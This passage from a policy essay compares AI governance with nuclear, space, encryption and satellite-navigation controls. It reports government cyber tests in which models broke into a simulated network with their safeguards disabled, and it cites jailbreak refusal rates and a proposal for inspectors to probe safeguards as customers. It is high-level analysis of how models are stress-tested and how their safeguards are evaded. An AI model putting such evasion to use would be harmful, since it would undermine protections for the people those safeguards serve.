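| 20 per cent | The point at which the IAEA calls uranium "highly enriched" | About 90 per cent |
| 60 per cent | Iran's most enriched stock | About 98 per cent |
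| 90 per cent | Nuclear weapons | All |

(These shares assume that the waste still contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235.)

There is no physical threshold at 20 per cent enrichment. A bomb gets steadily larger and less practical as the uranium's enrichment falls, so governments had to choose a level at which to treat it as a weapons concern.

### The historian's reply

Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that the thresholds between peaceful and dangerous nuclear use come from political, legal and technical negotiations rather than from the technology itself, and that most proliferation crises were disputes about where the line was.

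Iran, for example, has long insisted that the NPT gives it a right to enrich uranium for peaceful purposes, while American governments have at times demanded that it not enrich at all. The 2015 deal limited enrichment to 3.67 per cent for fifteen years. That level is reasonable for reactor fuel, but there is no physical reason to set the limit at exactly that figure.

India's 1974 nuclear test shows how hard it can be to separate peaceful use from dangerous use. India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion", which sounded less absurd then than it does now, because American and Soviet engineers had seriously tried to use nuclear explosions for excavation. But nobody could tell a peaceful nuclear explosive from a bomb, so the drafters of the NPT forbade non-nuclear-weapon states to make either. In Article V, they promised these states the benefits of peaceful explosions without making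 the explosives themselves. India had not joined the treaty, so its test did not break it.

Röhrlich's description doesn't fit every crisis. Iraq hid its programme because it knew it had crossed the line between peaceful and dangerous use. Her main point still holds, and it weakens a common argument against AI treaties, since the lack of an obvious line today doesn't mean governments could never agree on one. She adds that states adopted the nuclear controls they were willing to accept rather than the most foolproof ones.

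Part of Klyman and Piliero's contrast still holds. Diplomats could negotiate over 3.67 or 20 per cent because uranium enrichment can be measured on a scale, and once they agreed on a limit, inspectors could measure whether a sample exceeded it. AI has no comparable scale running from peaceful to dangerous. A threshold in computing power is based on the size of a training run, which does not indicate what anyone will do with the model.

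### Many small lines instead of one

Governments could also draw a separate line between peaceful and dangerous use for each application of AI, instead of one line for all of them. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn recommend roughly this in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They regard AI as a general-purpose technology, usable across most of the economy, rather than a weapon. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most important political use of nuclear technology is the bomb. By contrast, they expect most uses of AI to be commercial, or military but not weapons, such as software that helps officers make decisions.

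They also point out that a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and that even an old, crude bomb changes a country's position in the world. The value of AI, by contrast, rises gradually with its performance, so there is no obvious point at which a non-proliferation regime should step in. They accept that a future superintelligence might change this by giving its creator a lasting lead.

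Horowitz and Kahn would therefore rely mainly on the bodies that already regulate the activities AI is used for. Their regulatory models include the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. A medicines regulator would decide whether an AI system is safe enough to diagnose patients, and a banking regulator whether one may approve loans, without either having to decide whether AI in general is peaceful.

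This is a sensible way to govern most AI products, and much of it needs no new treaty. It works less well when someone misuses a general model outside any regulated sector. If a criminal uses a chatbot to break into a hospital's computers, no medical regulator is responsible for the chatbot. In June 2025 Horowitz and Kahn were unsure whether AI would help unskilled people build weapons of mass destruction. They compared its effect to that of having more physics PhDs, and nobody regulates advanced degrees like weapons. But a model, unlike a physicist, can be copied a million times, and the evidence of danger from cyberattacks is now much firmer than when they wrote.

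### How space law avoids the question

Space rockets and missiles are closely related, and the Outer Space Treaty does not divide them into peaceful and military types. Article IV lets states build any rocket but restricts how they use it, for example by banning them from placing nuclear weapons in orbit.

Klyman and Piliero want AI agreements to follow this approach. They also recommend the Incidents at Sea Agreement as a model. In it, the American and Soviet navies promised to give notice of certain dangerous activities and not to manoeuvre dangerously close to each other. The agreement restricts what ships do rather than how they are equipped, so better ships have not made it obsolete. They suggest that states could adapt the duty to give notice by warning one another of dangerous AI incidents or the start of large training runs.

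The paper's example from computing is the pledge that Presidents Obama and Xi made in 2015 not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks. Neither country could have stopped the other from learning to hack, but each could promise not to hack for that purpose. The paper favors a similar promise to limit AI in influence operations (the two countries' understanding of November 2026 concerns military AI). The precedent is only moderately encouraging, since within about three years American officials were accusing China of breaking the pledge.

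A rule on use also requires other states to notice the forbidden use, ideally before it does any harm. This became a problem in space as satellites grew more capable. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it. When the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, the Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle to count as one, and the United States refused. They never agreed on a ban. Detection is less of a problem for Article IV's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, because a nuclear warhead has no peaceful use there.

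### A model that finds software flaws

Software security is a hard test for both methods because attackers and defenders start with the same task, finding a mistake in a program that would let an outsider in. Defenders then fix the mistake, while attackers exploit it.

AI models have become very good at breaking into computer networks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests them, built a simulated company network with realistic security and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. No model had completed the institute's test on a small,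 weakly defended network until April.

The result came from a network with no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stresses that the institute had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the test shows what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

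AISI has also used frontier models for defence. Its staff spent two weeks using them to search a test version of their own research platform, and found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Other defenders are doing the same on a much larger scale. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel project, whose software runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month.

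Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Many of the attackers use software that security testers wrote to probe their clients' defences.

The nuclear method would require finding a step that only attackers need, as bomb-makers need uranium enriched to 90 per cent. Such a step is hard to find, because even defenders routinely write working attacks to prove that a flaw is serious enough to fix quickly. The space method avoids this difficulty, because states could agree not to break into one another's hospitals or power grids, whatever tools they use, and defenders could carry on as before. But nobody may know who broke into a network, whereas a satellite has a launching state. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, adds that a state may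 enter a rival's network for defensive reasons and later use the same access to attack. Detecting an intruder may therefore not reveal its purpose.

### What could a treaty still regulate?

One option is a rule based on what a model can do. OpenAI's safety policy already has a threshold of this kind. A model reaches the "Critical" level if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. When OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached this level, it stepped up the testing of its safeguards and security controls, and later released the model.

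A treaty that banned every model above the threshold would also take the best tools away from the people fixing the Linux kernel. It might well have to ban all very good programming models, since finding flaws depends largely on understanding code. A ban makes more sense for abilities with little peaceful use. Hickey's example is self-replication, in which a model copies itself onto other computers. A test for flaw-finding ability is more useful as a trigger for precautions than for a ban. Klyman and Piliero similarly ask governments to require risk assessments in secure facilities before a company releases an advanced model, much as some laboratories must assess dangerous research on viruses.

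A rule on use would barely burden defenders, and governments could agree on one without settling what counts as a dangerous model. But they would usually find out about a violation after the attack, and they might never prove who was responsible. The rule would also have little direct effect on criminals, who aren't parties to treaties. Klyman and Piliero would therefore hold states responsible for their companies' AI, as the Outer Space Treaty holds them responsible for their space companies. That gives governments a reason to supervise developers, though it doesn't settle what happens when a criminal in one country attacks a second country with a model from a third.

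The remaining option is to regulate access by requiring safeguards on who can use a powerful model and for what. OpenAI reports that, in its tests of attempts to trick models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk. Even at Astra's rate, an attacker who tried ten times would get through at least once in about six cases out of ten, if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company can suspend an account after repeated attempts, so watching for them probably matters as much as refusing them.

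Strict safeguards can also harm the people they are meant to protect. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), a senior official at the National Cyber Security Centre warns that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A model that refuses requests from a hospital's own security staff would make this worse. To address a similar problem in biology, Hickey proposes giving vetted researchers more capable versions of a model.

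Klyman and Piliero cite permissive action links, the coded locks that stop unauthorised people from setting off a nuclear weapon, as a nuclear precedent. They write that the United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union because each side was safer if the other's weapons had locks. AI companies in rival countries might share safeguards for the same reason. According to Hatz's summary, Ding (2024) studied such cases and found that sharing more complex safety technologies requires close cooperation and a lot of trust, since explaining them can expose secrets.

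None of this works for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the user can remove the safeguards. On cyber tasks, open models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in 2025, and AISI has since measured a smaller gap. That measurement predates the latest jumps in capability, so open models may take longer to catch up with those. Access rules on frontier models would therefore give defenders a head start of perhaps some months to find and fix flaws. This would help a great deal with software that its owners update quickly, but much less at a hospital that hasn't updated its computers in years.

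Access rules look like the best of these options for flaw-finding models, with a capability test to decide when the rules apply. They require distinguishing trustworthy users from untrustworthy ones, rather than peaceful AI from dangerous AI. That is also difficult, but banks and chemical exporters already have to do it every day.

### Making the difference easier to see

What states build also affects how easily they can tell peaceful uses from dangerous ones. In the early 1960s, American and Soviet space rockets looked much like their missiles and flew from similar launch pads. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets had become larger and still left from well-known sites. Each side could then count the other's missiles from orbit, and the arms control agreements of that decade did not use inspectors on the ground.

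Hickey, who worked at OpenAI when he wrote *The GPT Dilemma*, wants states to create such differences deliberately. He draws on the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The treaty did not restrict other missiles, so inspectors had to be able to recognise the banned ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the hardest case as the banned SS-20, which looked identical to the permitted SS-25 but carried a different arrangement of warheads. Experts developed a detector that could tell the two missiles apart by the neutrons they gave off.

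The detector worked because there was a physical difference to detect, but a civilian and a military AI system may run exactly the same weights. Hickey accepts that more general models will make this problem worse. He rates algorithms as the hardest part of AI to sort into civilian and military, and military hardware as the easiest. He therefore considers limits on weapons more practical than limits on the models inside them. Governments could, for instance, restrict which missiles or drones may carry advanced AI, while still allowing offices and laboratories to use the same models.

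He uses the American Aegis system as an example of how a narrow weapon can make a country's intentions clearer. Aegis can stop short- and medium-range missiles but does poorly against longer-range ones, so in 2009 the United States could plan to deploy it against Iran without alarming Russia very much. Vladimir Putin welcomed the decision. A more general AI system that could track any missile would not have been as reassuring.

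Hickey also proposes a "Digital Treaty on Open Skies", named after the agreement that let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. States would test one another's models, probably starting with allies. They would learn something about what those models can do, though presumably they would not get to test the models that interest them most. Hickey recognises that a government whose model can find a rival's mobile missile launchers would have good reason to keep that ability secret.

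His proposal to limit weapons has a serious weakness, which he acknowledges. An inspector can count drones but would have difficulty confirming which AI model a drone is running, and its owner can change the software after the inspector leaves. Even the INF Treaty's simple limit on range did not prevent disputes. The United States accused Russia of testing a new missile beyond 500 km, Russia insisted its range was only 480 km, and the treaty collapsed in 2019.

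The idea also helps least with the flaw-finding models. When Hickey wrote, turning civilian AI into a military capability usually took further development, testing and special hardware, which gave other states time to notice. AISI's test suggests that very little of this delay remains for cyberattacks. GPT-6.2 Astra is a commercial product, and the institute only had to turn off its safeguards. An attacker can run such a model from any rented server, so there is no missile or drone for a treaty to limit.

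## What changes when a technology is used by everyone and enters personal life?

An attacker can rent a frontier model through the same website that a student uses for help with an essay. Nuclear weapons are not available this way, and some writers conclude that the nuclear regime offers few lessons for AI. These writers tend to confuse two differences between the technologies. Universality of use is how widely people use a technology directly, rather than using only its distant products. Personal integration is how far a technology enters a person's work, conversations, decisions and relationships.

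Widespread use and a place in personal life don't always go together. Satellite navigation is close to universal, but receivers send nothing back to the satellites, so the operators learn nothing about who is using the signal. In the 1970s surgeons implanted a small number of plutonium-powered pacemakers, which is about as personal as nuclear technology has ever become. American regulators managed by tracking the devices and requiring hospitals to return them when patients died. AI chatbots have an enormous number of users and are also part of those users' private lives.

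### How many people use each technology?

A little over 400 power reactors operate in about 30 countries. They supply electricity to hundreds of millions of people, but hardly anyone outside the industry handles a reactor or its fuel. Several billion people use satellite navigation, mostly through their phones, but only the United States, Russia, the European Union and China run global systems.

ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by the end of September 2026, according to Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). Sina's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) reports that an OpenAI product head gave the same figure in early November. This is OpenAI's own count, and one person can have several accounts. It also leaves out people who use only rival products, including most users in China, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT. If the figure is roughly right, about one person in seven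 uses ChatGPT every week.

AI is not yet used by everyone. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's communications agency, estimated that 2.2 billion people, about a quarter of humanity, were still offline in 2025. The gap is probably narrowing, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports growth across regions and languages.

| | Nuclear power | Satellite navigation | AI chatbots |
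|---|---|---|---|
| **Producers** | About 30 countries with power reactors | Four operators of global systems | A handful of companies at the frontier, and many more behind it |
| **Users** | Anyone on a grid that a reactor supplies | Several billion people | More than 1.2 billion a week for ChatGPT alone |
| **What reaches the user** | Electricity | A radio signal with the time and the satellite's position | Answers, software and actions made to order |
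| **What the producer learns about the user** | How much electricity the customer used | Nothing | Whatever the user types or uploads |

### How far has AI entered work and private life?

Many people have tried AI at work, but far fewer rely on it. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that in August 2026, 53 per cent of American employees used it at work at least a few times a year, 32 per cent at least a few times a week, and 16 per cent every day. Daily use was 44 per cent in the technology industry, but between 8 and 17 per cent in seven of the ten industries Gallup tracks.

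*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing than before, while most notice no change in collaboration or mental effort. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a separate survey of 38,375 American adults, found that 9 per cent of workers save eight or more hours a week with AI, and that this group accounts for more than half of all the hours saved. These findings are self-reported, but they suggest that losing AI tomorrow would seriously disrupt the work of a minority and only inconvenience most of the others.

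The evidence on private use comes mainly from OpenAI. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) covers the ChatGPT accounts that individuals usually manage themselves. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 67.8 per cent of requests in September 2026 were unrelated to work, up from 48.4 per cent in July 2024. OpenAI samples a million messages a month from adult users, and a language model sorts them by topic. The sample leaves out business accounts and the company's coding agent, so the private share of all use must be lower.

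Practical guidance is the largest category of ChatGPT requests, at 28.1 per cent, according to *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026). It includes how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, and questions about health and fitness. Companionship is much rarer. Gizmodo reports that in OpenAI's 2025 research, about 2 per cent of messages came from people using ChatGPT as a therapist or a friend. But users were then sending more than 2.5 billion messages a day, so this was about 50 million a day. OpenAI also estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That was about 1.2 million people.

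### What does mass use change?

The IAEA safeguards about 1,300 facilities. ChatGPT has roughly 900,000 weekly users for each of those facilities, so an inspectorate could never check AI users one by one. Belfield's proposed agency would look only at a few developers and the largest data centres. Sina puts the number of businesses that use OpenAI's products at 2.5 million, and an agency that also licensed every one of them would need far more staff than the IAEA has.

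Mass use also makes halting a technology more disruptive, though how much depends largely on what is halted. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down all its reactors, which had supplied more than a quarter of its electricity, and for almost two years none ran. Households still had power because utilities burned more imported gas and coal.

Italy has tried something similar with AI on a small scale. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI cut the country off for about four weeks. The economists Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while more people used software to get around the block. A worldwide shutdown would be far more disruptive, because people now rely on AI and would have no working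 service abroad to connect to.

Few people propose that, however. Limits like Belfield's apply to new training runs and could let users keep the models they already have. Users would miss out on the next model, but people rarely campaign for a product they have never tried.

Users campaign for products they know. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. This shows that users can put pressure on a company, but not that they would oppose a safety rule. In a Gallup poll published a month later, 80 per cent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Heavy users may feel differently, and supporting a rule in a poll takes little effort, but AI's billion users would not necessarily oppose regulation.

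Public release is a more serious problem. Gibbons quotes a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay which finds "no comparable analog to the public release" of AI in the world of nuclear weapons. The quoted sentence gives no evidence for this, but the nuclear record mostly supports it. The closest equivalent was Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, but its recipients were a few dozen governments, which had to sign agreements about what they received. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, thinks the programme probably sped up the spread of nuclear weapons, though it also produced much of today's non-proliferation regime.

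The nuclear regime can also exempt small users. A state may ask the IAEA to exempt up to 1 kg in total of plutonium and enriched uranium from safeguards, for instance for laboratories and instruments. The exemption is safe because 1 kg is an eighth of a significant quantity of plutonium. The same reasoning doesn't apply to AI models. A customer who pays for a single month may use the same model as one who has paid for years, and a single good answer to a dangerous question may be enough to cause harm.

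With so many customers, even very rare intentions matter. If one ChatGPT user in a million wanted to cause serious harm, 1,200 such people would be using it every week. Most would lack the skill or give up, but people use these models to make up for skills they lack. A government has to deal with only one company before a release, but afterwards it depends on that company to notice these 1,200 users.

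### What happened when states tried to control encryption and the Internet?

If mass use makes a technology ungovernable, encryption and the Internet should be ungovernable, because almost everyone online now uses them. Vermeer compares AI with both, and with nuclear technology and genetic engineering.

Until the 1970s, encryption was a government business. Then academics invented public key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without agreeing on a key beforehand. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, feared losing much of its intelligence. It tried and failed to stop the government's science foundation from funding the research. It also told an engineers' institute that a symposium on cryptography would break arms export rules. The press portrayed this as harassment, and Congress held hearings.

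In 1979 the NSA tried talking to academics instead, and the two sides agreed on a limited security review of new research. Vermeer credits this agreement with the early success of the encryption controls. For the next two decades the United States treated encryption products as munitions. Companies could sell strong encryption abroad only if they made special arrangements, such as keeping a spare key for the authorities.

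Meanwhile, banks, online shops and hospitals came to need encryption, and the agreement collapsed. A 1996 report from the US National Academies concluded that the advantages of wider use outweighed the disadvantages. Legislation and free-speech cases weakened the controls further, and the government dismantled most of them within a few years.

Vermeer judges that the export controls very likely slowed the spread of strong encryption around the world. But determined users, who probably worried the intelligence agencies most, could still get it. American software firms also lost customers to foreign competitors. The controls were meant to protect national security, but they also left Americans easier to attack, because many products kept a weak "export-grade" setting for years after they needed it. Researchers were still finding security holes caused by that setting in 2015 and 2023.

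The Internet developed differently. The American government paid for much of its early development, privatised the main network in 1995, and left technical standards to private bodies. One of these, the Internet Engineering Task Force, later refused a government request to change its protocols to make communications easier for the authorities to read. Governments still gained some control because they could regulate the physical equipment that carries the traffic. Some also censor the system that translates website names into addresses. States have blocked parts of the Internet even though about 6 billion people use it.

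The two histories suggest that the number of users matters less than what a government is trying to control. Encryption is mathematics and software, which anyone can copy, and each new commercial user became another opponent of the controls. The Internet depends on cables and exchanges, which are fixed in place. Vermeer therefore warns against AI policies that rely mainly on restricting the distribution of software or model weights. He thinks an "IAEA for AI" might suit models that pose serious risks, require great resources to build and use, and depend on physical assets that governments can monitor.

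The evidence for this is fairly weak. Vermeer chose the four technologies mainly because influential people already cite them as models, and four cases are too few to isolate the effect of mass use. American courts' protection of free speech also helped to end the encryption controls, and many countries have no equivalent. He thinks the security risks of encryption are probably smaller than those people fear from AI, so governments might resist commercial pressure for longer with AI.

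### What changes when AI enters private life?

Inspectors at a nuclear plant may learn trade secrets, but they are unlikely to learn about people's private lives. Inspectors at an AI company might, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and employers, and OpenAI stores these conversations on its servers.

How much inspectors would learn about users depends on what the treaty requires them to check. Counting chips or measuring a data centre's electricity use reveals nothing about any user. Checking a company's training data could reveal more, since OpenAI, for example, trains on conversations from personal accounts unless the user opts out. Checking whether the company catches people who misuse its model would be the most intrusive, because the obvious way to do it is to read a sample of conversations.

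Outsiders have already obtained such samples. In January 2026 a federal judge in New York upheld an order for OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to newspapers that were suing it over copyright. OpenAI had objected on privacy grounds. A court can impose confidentiality on both sides and punish anyone who breaks it. An international agency would find this harder, particularly if some of its inspectors came from rival states. Few governments would want foreign officials reading their citizens' conversations, and the citizens would have reasons to object too.

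Statistics are a less intrusive option. No human reads the messages behind OpenAI's usage figures, and the company adds random noise to every number that it publishes. Rijo reports that the noise for recent months meets a standard called differential privacy, with a parameter, epsilon, of 1. In the usual definition, adding or removing one person's data can then change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most

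e¹ ≈ 2.7

so a reader can infer very little about any one user. OpenAI also withholds any figure that rests on 100 or fewer requests (after weighting). This is good for privacy and bad for a safety inspection. Someone looking for attempts to build a biological weapon would be looking for exactly the kind of rare request that these rules hide. The company also runs the classifier itself, so an inspector would have to trust it or find some way to test it.

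A more promising method is for inspectors to pose as customers. They could open accounts, send dangerous requests, and record how often the model helps and how soon the company suspends the accounts, all without seeing anyone else's conversations. This would test a company's safeguards fairly well, though it would not show how many real attackers had already evaded them.

The NPT and the Outer Space Treaty give rights almost entirely to states. The NPT's right to nuclear energy, for example, belongs to the treaty's parties and not to their citizens. But people who use AI have individual rights, such as the protection against arbitrary interference with privacy in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. An inspectorate with access to their conversations would need rules on what it may keep and a way for them to complain, and the IAEA offers little as a model for either.

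Sudden, enormous risks, such as a biological attack, prompted the proposals for an AI agency. Personal use brings other harms, which build up slowly, one person at a time. A lonely user may come to depend on a chatbot, or a company may design one to manipulate its customers into staying longer. Nuclear safeguards define a "significant quantity" of material, roughly the amount needed to make a bomb, but nobody has defined a similar threshold for dependence. The 0.15 per cent of users with signs of attachment may include people whom the chatbot helps as well as people whom it harms.

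Countries also need one another less in dealing with these harms. A state can protect teenagers from manipulative chatbots even if its neighbours do not, whereas a state that gives up nuclear weapons worries about whether its neighbours have done so. It may still struggle to enforce its chatbot rules against a foreign company, but national law is a natural place to begin for this kind of harm. In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) go further and argue that governing AI at home is the harder and more urgent task in general. That seems right for dependence and manipulation, but less convincing for an engineered virus, which could spread from a country with weak rules to one with strict ones.

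The United States is already using its consumer law. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. The subpoenas reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). A year earlier it had ordered seven companies to explain how they check whether companion chatbots harm children.

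The FTC didn't need a new AI law for any of this, because it can already act against companies that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Under this test, the FTC can weigh a product's harm to a few users against its benefits to most, which it couldn't do under a ban above a fixed threshold. But the FTC usually acts after people have complained of harm. The probe also covers safety incidents, so it doesn't fit neatly into a division between personal and catastrophic risks. It has not yet produced any findings, but Anthropic has said that it could bring significant costs and change how the company designs its models.

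Governments with different values sometimes agree about personal harms. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires companion chatbots to remind children at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person and should take a break. In December 2025 China's internet regulator proposed a similar reminder for anyone who uses a humanlike chatbot for more than two hours without stopping. But since 2023 China has also required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and an American court would almost certainly strike down such a rule as a restriction on speech. A treaty could perhaps require reminders, but it could hardly set one standard for what a chatbot may say about politics, religion or sex.

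Nuclear safeguards avoid this problem because 8 kg of plutonium is equally dangerous under any government. An AI treaty could avoid much of it by covering only a few dangers that every government fears and leaving the rest of a chatbot's behaviour to national law. Vermeer discusses user privacy and biased decisions mainly in his low-risk scenario, where he suggests that governments could leave most of the governance to the private sector. But the same chatbot can give marriage advice and look for flaws in a bank's software, so a treaty on attacks and a national privacy law would often apply to the same company's records.

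### Does mass use rule out a nuclear-style regime?

Bremmer and Suleyman, a political scientist and an AI executive, wrote in *The AI power paradox* (2023) that because AI was spreading faster than ever, "the nuclear comparison looks ever more out of date". They gave no figures on users. Their main example was Meta's Llama-1 model, which leaked onto the Internet within days of its debut. The leak shows how easily people can copy a model, which is a separate problem from how many people use one. ChatGPT's growth has since confirmed that AI spreads quickly, but it has not shown that this makes nuclear-style controls useless.

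Bremmer and Suleyman themselves give a good reason for doubt when they write that, outside China, a handful of companies control what AI models can do, who can access them and how people may use them. If so, a government that controls those few companies has considerable influence over a billion users. But Bremmer and Suleyman also warn that smaller competitors and open models could end the companies' dominance.

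In France, where reactors generate most of the electricity, practically everyone uses nuclear power, but nuclear inspectors don't have to visit households. The dangerous material stays at the plant, and the electricity that reaches homes is the same as electricity from a wind turbine.

Satellite navigation is closer to AI, because the product itself can be dangerous. A signal that guides a taxi can also guide a missile. To reduce this risk, the United States at first deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, so that positions could be off by up to about 100 metres. Users got around this with stations at known locations, which measured the error and broadcast a correction. The US Coast Guard itself ran a network of such stations for ships. President Clinton ended the policy in May 2000.

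Dozens of governments also restrict exports of satellite navigation receivers that still work at speeds above 600 metres per second, a capability useful in missiles but not in taxis. This control has lasted longer than the policy of making the signal worse for everyone, which gave everyone a reason to undermine it. The export limit affects very few people, and most users have never heard of it. Satellite navigation also shows that space technology, unlike nuclear weapons, has long had something like a public release. The operator and the exporting countries devised these controls, without any contribution from the Outer Space Treaty.

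AI resembles electricity while a company is making a model, because the dangers at that stage arise at a few companies, however many people later use the product. These dangers include theft of the weights and loss of control over a system still in testing. Inspections of training runs and controls on chip exports could therefore still work once AI is in mass use, at least while frontier training needs large data centres. But mass use gives companies a legitimate reason to build such data centres, so finding one is weaker evidence of a violation than finding an undeclared enrichment plant. Mass use also brings in revenue, which pays for larger training runs and for lobbying.

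Once a model is on sale, AI is more like satellite navigation, except that its dangerous uses are harder to block. A missile needs an unusual receiver, but an attacker can use the same kind of laptop and account as everybody else. Refusing dangerous requests is the nearest equivalent to the speed limit on receivers, since most users never run into it. If refusals become so broad that doctors and security staff can't do their work, many legitimate users will look for ways around them, as they did with the weakened GPS signal.

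Mass use most weakens a nuclear-style regime's power to withdraw something already in use. An inspector can seal a store of plutonium without inconveniencing the public. Sina reports that more than 35 million people a week use OpenAI's tools for office work and programming. Shutting off the model behind those tools would interrupt a lot of ordinary business, so a regulator would probably hesitate unless the danger was obvious. A treaty should therefore put its strictest checks before release and require companies to keep an older model ready, so that users have a replacement if a dangerous model is withdrawn.

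Personal use is another reason the split between producers and users is incomplete. An electricity company can ignore what its customers do, because the electricity it supplies will not help them build a bomb. An AI company that wants to stop attackers has to monitor everyone's requests, at least with software, and no company can monitor how open models are used. A treaty that supervised only producers would spare users international inspection, but it would also require companies to monitor those users. It would then need to limit how long companies may keep what they learn and when they may share it with a government.

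## Which states would have to take part, and on what terms?

Almost all the companies that train frontier models are American or Chinese, so a treaty to supervise them would need those two governments before any others. The United States and the Soviet Union, also rivals, failed to agree on controlling atomic energy in 1946 but agreed to treaties on outer space in 1967 and nuclear non-proliferation in 1968. The changes over those two decades are probably the best evidence of what the United States and China would need to reach an agreement.

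### The Baruch Plan

The plan began as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which a group of American officials, executives and scientists wrote in early 1946. The group proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant, leaving safer work to individual countries. They did not trust a ban backed by inspectors, because if states could run their own enrichment plants, inspectors would have to guess what each plant was for. Under the proposal, any government with its own enrichment plant would be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for.

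Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose as negotiator, presented a tougher version to the UN in June 1946. He wanted violators punished swiftly, with no country able to veto the punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the authority was working. Until then it would keep its monopoly, while other countries opened their territory to inspectors.

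The Soviet Union replied five days later by proposing the opposite order. States would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy them within three months, then discuss controls, and the veto would stay. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a post on LessWrong, describes the American offer as intrusive inspections in return for "a pinky promise" to disarm eventually. The Soviet offer was just as lopsided, because it asked the United States to give up the world's only nuclear weapons before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

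In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no effect without Soviet consent. Talks continued until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952.

In a 2025 RAND report, Boudreaux and colleagues blame the plan's failure on its unfairness. Zaidi and Dafoe give a longer list of causes, which Hatz summarises as Cold War tensions, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and domestic politics. Stalin had ordered a full-scale bomb programme in August 1945 and might have refused any terms. The plan's failure therefore doesn't show that a fairer offer would have succeeded.

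Hatz writes that Emery-Xu and colleagues want to revive the idea of international control, this time for AI, though they accept that it has no modern precedent and would require states to give up a lot of sovereignty.

### What changed by the 1960s?

By the early 1960s each superpower could destroy the other's cities, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had brought them close to doing so. Until then, the Soviet Union had refused to ban weapons in orbit unless the United States also closed its missile bases abroad. In 1963 it dropped that condition, and the UN General Assembly called on all states to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. The two countries had thus settled the most important military rule of the Outer Space Treaty before diplomats began drafting it in 1966.

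The NPT came about in a similar way. In Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, Robichaud describes a "tacit partnership" between the superpowers, who began serious negotiations in Geneva in 1965. The Soviet Union mainly wanted to keep nuclear weapons away from West Germany, and the United States gave up a plan for a shared NATO nuclear fleet. In August 1967 the two governments submitted identical drafts, leaving the article on safeguards blank because they had not yet agreed on it. Mexico and other countries then obtained stronger wording on peaceful uses and disarmament, but they were working from the superpowers' text.

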